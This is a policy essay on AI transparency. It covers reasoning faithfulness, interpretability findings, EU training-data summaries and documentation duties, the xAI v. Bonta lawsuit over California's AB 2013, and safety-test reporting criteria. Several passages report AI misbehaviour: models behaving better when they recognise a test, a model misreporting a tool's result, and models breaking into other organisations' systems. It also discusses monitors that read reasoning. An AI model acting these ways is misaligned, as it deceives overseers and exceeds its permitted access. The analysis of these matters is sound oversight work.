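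But a model's written reasoning does sometimes affect its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether the rest of the text followed them, and found that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning influences what follows. This makes sense, because a model may depend on its written steps in a long calculation but does not need them for a question it can answer at once. A faithfulness score from multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves on a week-long programming project.

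### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability offers a check that doesn't rely on what the model writes, and Anthropic has included some interpretability findings in its system cards. In an experiment described in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on that recognition. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also used interpretability to investigate particular behaviours, such as the model sometimes reporting a different result from the one a tool had returned.

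Such findings can expose a false explanation, but they cover only a few behaviours that the developer chose to study. A rejected applicant cannot learn from them why she was turned down. Researchers are trying to make the method more general. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), for example, puts a model's internal computation into words to detect unfaithful reasoning.

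None of the four documents requires a developer to publish interpretability evidence. IEEE 7001 has no level for it. TS 6254 describes methods that could produce some of it, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 12792 has an entry for access to a system's internal elements, but the taxonomy doesn't require developers to fill it in. The developer decides which experiments to run and which to report, so if a card lacks such evidence, a reader can't tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the experiment.

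### Whether to require explanations now

The main argument for waiting is that the measurements are unreliable. If a law required models to acknowledge 80% of influences, Qwen3.5-27B would fail under one of Young's methods and pass with a nearly perfect score under the other. Waiting may not solve this, since Young cites theoretical work suggesting that faithful reasoning is inherently hard to achieve and verify. Developers could also train their models to mention the kinds of hint the tests use, which would raise the score without making the rest of the reasoning more accurate.

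False explanations can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues mention a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. A job applicant given a plausible but wrong reason for her rejection may be worse off than one given no reason, because she could spend months earning a qualification that would have made no difference.

Winfield and colleagues anticipated the complaint that learning systems would do badly on their scale, and replied that assessment is valuable "even–and especially–if" it exposes gaps. Young's results support them, because a company choosing between a model that acknowledges 40% of influences and one that acknowledges 90% would want to know which is which. Partly faithful reasoning can also help catch misconduct, since a monitor that reads it will detect some cases even if it misses others. Tests of faithfulness can be cheap, too. Young paid $48.99 to have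 Claude Sonnet 4 judge all 10,276 answers.

The objections are much stronger against requiring models to explain themselves to a set standard than against requiring developers to publish how they tested their models' explanations and what they found. Developers can publish this without an agreed measure if they describe the hints and the judge and release enough of the transcripts for others to score them again, as Young did. A similar rule for interpretability could require developers to list all the experiments they ran, including those that found nothing, so that they couldn't publish only the favorable ones. Neither rule would stop developers from training their models for the test, but outsiders with access to a model could try hints that its developer had not used.

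For a decision about one person, it is safer to test the system than to ask it for its reasons. The recruiter could delete the senior partner's note, rerun the application several times because a language model's answers vary, and see whether the candidate is still rejected. The CJEU's ruling already leaves room for explanations of this kind. Phillips and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model whenever one is as accurate as an opaque one. For many credit decisions, a score that adds up a few facts about the customer may be accurate enough, and the company can then explain a refusal without asking a language model.

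## The EU's model documentation form and training-data summary

Only the developer of a general-purpose model knows how it trained the model and on what data, so companies that build on the model depend on the developer for this information. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the downstream providers that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The public is entitled to read only the summary.

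Developers can meet the first two obligations by filling in the Model Documentation Form, which is part of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

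### One form, three recipients

The rules for using the form come from Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. Each entry has boxes for three possible recipients: the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models), national authorities and downstream providers. These are some of the entries in the *Model Documentation Form*:

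| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (mostly weights) | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
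| Types and sources of data, by category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

The remaining entries cover basic facts such as release dates, licences and any earlier model on which the developer based this one.

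Most of the written answers are short. The recommended length for the architecture description is 20 words, and the form's example, "a transformer architecture", would fit nearly every large language model. The recommended length for the training process is 400 words. The sample answer describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on human preferences. A developer could write much the same about most chatbots, so the entry will be useful only if the AI Office expects more than the sample provides.

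The numbers are harder to misrepresent. The AI Office gets a more exact figure for training compute than national authorities do, which matters because the Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it, but a national authority might see 10²⁵ for both.

Developers report training energy in megawatt-hours, and can write "N/A" if they can't estimate it because a compute or hardware provider hasn't given them the necessary information. For the energy a model consumes in use, they report only the computation it needs for a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), because the energy also depends on factors other than the model.

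The form has no entry for test results. For the most advanced models, these belong in the reports required by the Code's safety chapter.

Developers are supposed to send downstream providers the entries meant for them without waiting to be asked. Authorities get theirs only if the AI Office requests them, either for itself or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and can ask only for the entries that are strictly necessary for the task. It may therefore hold no documentation on a model until it has a reason to ask. So that the record still exists by then, signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release on the EU market.

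Article 78 of the Act obliges recipients to respect trade secrets and protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. The form also gives some recipients rounder numbers, which would reveal less in a leak. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU wanted an authority or court to weigh secrecy against the customer's interest each time. The form's drafters instead weighed the interests in advance for each entry, which is much faster and stops a developer from reopening the argument whenever the AI Office asks for its compute figure. But no entry takes account of the interests of journalists or applicants, because they are not recipients. Oliver and Bommasani only encourage signatories to consider publishing parts of the form.

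### What a maker of hiring software would receive

A company that builds a job-application screening tool on a signatory's model, for example, should automatically receive a description of the model's intended uses, instructions for integrating it, the categories of training data and a description of how the developer cleaned and processed that data. It would not receive the entry on how the developer looked for bias in the data, although bias in the model could make the company's tool discriminate against applicants.

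It's hard to see which trade secret this omission protects. The recommended length for the bias entry is 200 words, yet the company receives up to about 300 words on data processing, which seem more likely to contain proprietary techniques.

The company can still ask for more information. Signatories have to answer a downstream provider's questions, normally within 14 days, if the provider needs the answers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. But signatories can take their trade secrets into account, so a company with little bargaining power may get a vague reply. If a national authority later investigates the screening tool, the authority can obtain the bias entry through the AI Office.

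Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. A hiring company that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have to rely on the model card.

### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Unlike the form, the official template for this summary is mandatory, and developers of open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the reasoning behind it. A summary must cover every stage from initial training to fine-tuning. It can leave out material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question, such as web pages found through a search engine.

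The required detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
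| Websites it crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Its own users | Whether it used their chats or data from its other products, and which products |
| Output of other AI models | The models' names if they are on the market, and otherwise some information about them |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type, and developers can't split a dataset to get under this limit. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data because, in the Commission's view, the rightsholders already know about the deals they signed.

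Developers report the total amount of data only in very broad ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one dataset in the middle range could be 10,000 times the size of another. Developers also don't have to disclose how much of the data came from each source. Meta's card for the first LLaMA model gave a percentage for every source, which is more than EU law now requires. The think tank Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for weakening that proposal. The Commission replies that a summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and that the exact mix is commercially sensitive.

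### How a newspaper could use it

EU copyright law contains an exception for text and data mining, but rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights. Suppose a newspaper did so in March 2024, in a machine-readable file that disallows crawling. To enforce its rights against an AI developer, the newspaper needs to know whether and when the developer copied its articles.

A properly completed summary would give the newspaper the crawler's name, which it could search for in its server records. The collection dates would indicate whether the crawler was active after the opt-out, and the list of domains might confirm that the articles went into the training data. The developer must also describe which opt-out methods it respects, so the newspaper could check whether its own method was among them. It could then negotiate a licence or go to court with some evidence.

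A pending case shows what can happen without such evidence. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the CJEU. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the CJEU's adviser found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the training questions hypothetical and inadmissible, but accepted those about the chatbot's answers. His opinion does not bind the judges.

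But a small publisher might get no such evidence even from a summary that meets every requirement. A developer that crawls two million domains has to name only 200,000 of them, and the owners of the other 1.8 million can't tell for certain from the summary whether their sites were used. The Commission recommends that developers tell these owners on request, but developers can refuse. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule.

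The list also covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It counts as a public dataset, so they have to name and link to it but don't have to list the sites in it. If a newspaper knows which edition of Common Crawl a developer used, it can check whether that edition contains its articles.

The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the template correctly but does not investigate whether the training data contained a particular work. The Commission leaves such disputes to mediation and the national courts.

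### Grading the summaries

Large developers were slow to publish training-data summaries. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google Gemini 3 and Mistral its 3-series without meaningful summaries. The obligation already applied to new models, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

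The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has since tracked and graded the summaries. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study funded by Mozilla. The method breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer has given its name and, separately, its contact details. An assessor awards 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and important checks carry more weight. A second assessor verifies the result.

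The checks produce two grades, each from A to F. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers accessibility and comprehension, meaning how easily people can find, navigate and understand the information in order to act on it.

In January 2026, the Lab found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% (a D) and 25% (an F). Microsoft had answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A public research project and small developers had managed to fill in the template, which suggests that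 a lack of resources does not explain why the large companies had not published summaries.

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The Lab also offered to discuss its findings with the four developers that had published summaries. Only the Apertus team had responded by the time of the study, accepting the criticisms and promising to take them into account in its next summary.

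More developers had published summaries by the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the Lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38. It judged that another 20 models should have had one, not counting those with a deadline in 2027. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had all published something by then, so the prospect of fines had probably encouraged publication, but it had done less to improve the content.

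Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which edition they had used, so the newspaper can't check whether its site was included. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Mistral and other companies did not identify their crawlers, so site owners can't block them by name.

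Other answers were too vague to rely on. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a specific method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Google covered families of models with one document despite significant differences in how it had trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often showed such differences. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of a separate summary could be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna, but the Lab could not tell whether it was. Among Chinese developers, the Lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

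Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The Lab came across some others almost by accident, so it may have missed some in both January and August. The AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives a later count of 80 summaries found and 46 models without one.

A C from the Lab does not prove that a developer broke the law. Blankvoort and colleagues treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer more, so a summary that meets only the legal minimum loses points. They acknowledge that they had no input from copyright holders or other intended readers on what would be useful. The assessors also had no access to the training data, so a clearly written summary that concealed a dataset could still get an A.

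The missing domain lists are much stronger evidence than the grades, because the list is mandatory and anyone can see whether it is there. Developers may have omitted it because a site's owner could use it as evidence in a lawsuit, and because leaving it out carried no risk of a fine until August 2026.

Even complete summaries would not satisfy some critics. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that listing a dataset's contents does little for accountability while the developer's practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. This criticism applies especially well to the EU, where developers that use the documentation form must explain their key training choices, but only the authorities can request the explanation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data-transparency rules to nutrition labels and finds that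 policymakers have made little use of research on which disclosures work.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office took its first formal step three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. On 24 August 2026 it sent developers letters headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

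*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could therefore demand the missing lists of crawled domains. The developer would send them to the Commission, so a newspaper would not automatically see them. The Commission would still have to make the developer correct its public summary.

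The requests covered two subjects, one of which was copyright. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. This suggests that the AI Office first targeted missing summaries and unanswered questions, and that a developer that published a poor summary may not have received a request.

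The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not say which developers the Commission had written to. She said it had not written to all of them because it had already been in close contact with some.

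In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had reportedly found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked them in November for more information, including the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and any resulting changes to their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

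A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and the Commission can then fine it for failing to answer. The Commission can also test a model and order corrective measures. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can restrict a model's availability in the EU as well. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

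No fine or formal finding had become public by early December 2026. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to let the Commission use all its powers, including removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The documentation form already entitles the AI Office to a compute figure with two significant digits, but the Office would need data-centre records or similar evidence to verify it.

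## xAI v. Bonta: trade secrets against training-data disclosure

California requires a training-data summary that is shorter and vaguer than the EU's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The company argues that the law would destroy its trade secrets and violate its right to free speech.

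### The twelve items of AB 2013

Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024. California Civil Code section 3111 requires a developer to post documentation about its training data on its website before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The duty covers free and paid systems released since January 2022. "Developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, so a company that fine-tunes another firm's model for public use must also post a summary. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts only systems for security, operating aircraft, and national defence.

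The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which has to address these topics:

| | Topic | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| 2 | Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose |
| 3 | Size | The number of data points, in general ranges if it prefers |
| 4 | Type | What kinds of data points the datasets contain |
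| 5 | Intellectual property | Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain |
| 6 | Acquisition | Whether it bought or licensed the datasets |
| 7 | Personal information | Whether the datasets include any |
| 8 | Consumer information | Whether they include aggregate data about consumers |
| 9 | Processing | Whether it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
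| 10 | Collection | The period of collection, and whether it is continuing |
| 11 | First use | When it first used the datasets in development |
| 12 | Synthetic data | Whether it used synthetic data generation in development |

Half of the items begin with "whether", and it is unclear if a yes or no is enough. Unlike the EU template, the list does not expressly require developers to name the websites they crawled. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might learn of a dataset to check and the years of collection, as Popular AI explains, but she can't search for her own work.

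AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a training-data summary must be, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted theirs. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. xAI posted a similarly general document "as a precaution", then argued in court that California might demand more.

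### Property, speech and vagueness

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a trade secret's value lies in the right to exclude others from it. Forced publication ends that right, and California offers no compensation.

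xAI describes this as a taking in itself. As a fallback it relies on a three-part test that courts apply to regulations: how far the rule upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, how much value it destroys, and what kind of government action it is. On expectations, xAI points out that it began investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen the claim. But xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, months after the governor had signed, and it could hardly have counted on complete secrecy for data it collected after that.

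California's main argument is that AB 2013 does not take xAI's property. Bonta told the court that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). On appeal, the state's lawyers added that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

The speech claim could reach much further. The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. xAI wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to that interest. Its best precedent is a 2024 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that test to a California law requiring social-media companies to report on their content moderation. xAI also argues that the exemptions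 for aircraft and defence favour some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj finds this argument weak, and it is, because an exemption for aircraft systems does not favour any viewpoint.

The state regards the summaries as facts about a product, which governments may require companies to disclose under a far more lenient test. *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which the nonprofit LASST filed with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. xAI compares them to the formula for Coca-Cola, according to Swift (2026) in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. Both comparisons assume an answer to the disputed question of how much detail the law requires.

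xAI bases its third claim, vagueness, on that uncertainty. It argues that a developer can't tell whether "dataset" means each website or the public internet as a whole, or whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

### The March ruling and the appeal

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his reasoning on speech and vagueness. He held that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they give potential customers information about a product. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He was inclined to use the more lenient test for factual disclosures, but the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside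 misleading advertising.

xAI had argued that its dataset information might have no value to consumers at all, which in Bernal's view "strains credulity". A customer could want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and that the statute follows "high-level summary" with a precise list. He left open whether the duty covers only datasets used in training or also those a developer used elsewhere in development.

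The ruling is a narrow victory for the state, because Bernal denied the motion over xAI's lack of evidence. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim once both sides had produced evidence, which might show that the summaries do little for consumers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes him faulting the company for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Courts can receive details of secrets under seal, so xAI could support its trade-secret claim without making them public.

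The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused his proceedings, and developers must keep publishing training-data disclosures in the meantime. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, because consumers might be curious about almost any fact. Intermediate scrutiny sets at least a partial limit by requiring a substantial state interest, and Bernal noted that curiosity alone is generally not one.

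The appeals judges only have to decide whether xAI gets temporary relief, but their reasoning could affect other statutes. xAI wants to confine the lenient test to advertising that might deceive people, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call into question two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as well as long-standing disclosure rules in finance and health. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports the same fear among legal experts. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises its brief to the court, argues instead for applying a lenient test to any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products.

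### Four possible secrets

xAI's property claim fails if AB 2013 doesn't force it to publish a trade secret. Under federal and California law, information is a trade secret if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. European law uses nearly the same test.

xAI has a good case on effort. All its employees sign confidentiality terms, and they can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project requires. The harder question is value. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions, because a rival can copy from the details directly.

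A hypothetical developer of a legal chatbot trains on 3 million court opinions from public websites and on 400,000 briefs that it licenses from a private archive. It shows its model each opinion once and each brief four times, and it drops any document that a quality-scoring program rates below 0.7.

| Item | Could it be a trade secret? | What a high-level summary reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset names | Yes, for a private or unexpected source; no, for one that everybody uses | The kind of source, and possibly its owner |
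| Dataset sizes | Perhaps, if exact | A range, such as 1–10 million documents |
| Data mixture | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Filtering methods | Yes, for the scoring program and its cut-off; no, for routine steps such as removing duplicates | That the developer filtered the data, and why |

The archive's name is the detail a rival could use fastest, by calling the archive and buying the same briefs. xAI gives a similar example, in which most developers collect legal data from court websites while one gains an advantage from a less obvious source. The statute's phrase "sources or owners" leaves unclear whether the chatbot's developer could write "licensed legal documents" or would have to name the archive. OpenAI's summary takes the first approach. If California accepts that approach, xAI loses the strongest part of its claim about names.

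Mixture is the best candidate of the four. xAI cites a court decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret even if each part is known. But none of the twelve items requires developers to disclose proportions. Even exact sizes would mislead a rival here, because briefs make up 12% of the chatbot's documents but, with repetition, 35% of what the model is trained on. A rival would learn more if California required a separate size for each dataset, and more still if the developer used every document equally often.

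xAI argues that competitors who knew the sizes of its datasets could work out what they themselves lack. That may be true of an exact count for a specialised dataset, but it's difficult to see how a range of 1 million to 10 million would help anyone. Filtering is different, because a good cut-off may have taken months of experiments to find. Under item 9, though, the developer has to say only whether it cleaned the data and for what purpose. The chatbot's developer could write that it removed low-quality text without revealing the 0.7 cut-off.

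### The argument for secrecy

xAI's case against disclosure rests on three assumptions: its dataset information is secret, rivals would gain from it, and the harm to xAI outweighs any benefit to the public.

Other developers have published the kind of details that xAI wants to protect. Meta did so for its first LLaMA model, and the Apertus team did so in its EU summary. These examples suggest that a developer can survive the disclosure, although a company can still keep its own details secret when competitors publish theirs. xAI could reply that Apertus is a public research project with little to lose, and that Meta was vaguer about its next model.

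xAI claims that disclosure would lead competitors to "immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". Its later brief to the appeals court adds that even a partial account could show them what to collect. This is plausible for the private archive of briefs, but much less so for broad categories, since serious developers already know that others train on the public internet. Rivals also can't acquire some sources even once they know about them. A developer that owns a social network, for example, can name it without having to share the posts. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least as much to protect, and the fact that both published summaries instead of suing also weakens xAI's claim, although they may have been able to do so only by disclosing very little.

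xAI's weakest assumption is that ordinary customers lack the expertise to judge a dataset and care instead about how a model performs, which they can learn from model cards and outside testers. xAI is probably right that few people will read a summary of the training data before opening a chatbot, but test scores also depend on that data. If the data included a test's questions and answers, a high score may show memory instead of ability. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which AI researchers list this problem, known as benchmark contamination, among those that undisclosed data can conceal, along with personal information and illegal material. LASST also lists readers with more specific needs, such as artists who want to know whether developers pay for their data and buyers in regulated industries who worry about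 liability.

California's argument that a few general sentences satisfy the law creates a problem for the state, because such general sentences do little for any of these readers. OpenAI's summary reveals almost nothing to a competitor, but it also wouldn't help anyone detect contamination.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Developers have a separate reason for secrecy, which concerns a model's outputs rather than its training data. In distillation, a developer sends a "teacher" model many prompts, stores the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. This requires neither the teacher's weights nor its training data. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival with ordinary paid access can try it too, and American developers have accused Chinese developers of doing so without permission.

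Written reasoning makes the copying more effective. When a teacher model shows its working on a hard mathematics problem, rather than just the final number, the student model can learn the method and apply it to other problems. Trade-secret law offers little protection for text that a developer shows to every paying customer, so some developers withhold the raw reasoning.

This is a more convincing reason for secrecy than the one xAI gives about datasets, because a rival can train a model directly on the reasoning text. But keeping the reasoning secret also does more harm, because outsiders who can't read it can't test it for faithfulness or monitor it for misconduct. Giving vetted researchers the raw text, with a limit on how much they can collect, would let them run such tests while making large-scale copying difficult.

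Distillation also weakens xAI's claim that a dataset summary would let rivals replicate its models, because rivals can use it to copy some of a model's abilities without knowing anything about its training data. AB 2013 would also do little to settle an accusation of distillation. Under item 12, a developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data, but a company that had trained on a rival's outputs could truthfully answer yes without naming the rival. The EU template requires developers to name the models whose outputs they trained on, if those models are on the market.

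### Redaction, a regulator or an inspector

xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential. California could fix this by allowing redaction, as it already does in SB 53. The chatbot's developer would publish its summary with the archive's name removed, and much of the property claim would go with it. The drawback is that the developer makes the first decision about what is secret. A reader who comes to a gap can't tell whether it hides a valuable supplier or an embarrassing one, unless the developer has to give a reason and keep the full version for a court.

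Disclosing training data details only to a regulator protects trade secrets better than publishing them and allows more exact answers. The regulator could receive the 35% share and the 0.7 cut-off, compare them with other developers' figures and ask questions. But the regulator would need staff who understand the answers, and a leak could expose several companies' secrets at once. Confidential disclosure would also abandon AB 2013's purpose of informing the public, since customers could not use the information to choose between chatbots.

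An inspector bound to secrecy can examine the data and publish only the conclusion. This method suits the illustrator's question well, because the inspector could search Grok's training data for her drawings and report whether they are there without revealing the mixture or the filters. American courts already have a tool for this, the protective order, which lets the parties to a lawsuit use confidential material but forbids them to pass it on. xAI cites such an order, from a case against OpenAI, as proof that training data are secret, but the order is at least as good an argument that people can examine secret data without destroying the secret. The main problem is cost, because the illustrator would have to sue before anyone looked, and few illustrators can afford a lawsuit just to get that answer.

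The best remedy depends on the item. Inspection is best for questions about particular works, a regulator can hold the details of the data mixture and filtering, and redaction is enough for the name of a confidential supplier. Much of the rest needs no protection. In its motion, xAI objects to the items on copyright, personal information and consumer data only if California wants more than a yes or no.

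## Reporting a safety test: the STREAM criteria and the EU's Model Report

xAI told the court that customers can judge a model by its performance instead of its training data. For the most serious risks, that means relying on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer obtained it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a list of what a report must contain before an outsider can judge a test. The EU's Code of Practice makes signatories send much of the same information to the AI Office but lets them publish far less.

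### Twenty-eight criteria

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It is a voluntary checklist, and 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

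| Group | Criteria | What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker in question, which scores would cause concern, and a sample question | A test can be difficult without having much to do with weapons |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | The format affects the difficulty, and a model used as a grader may favour its own family |
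| Elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability | An attacker may try harder than the testers did |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions | A developer could otherwise pick the most reassuring result |
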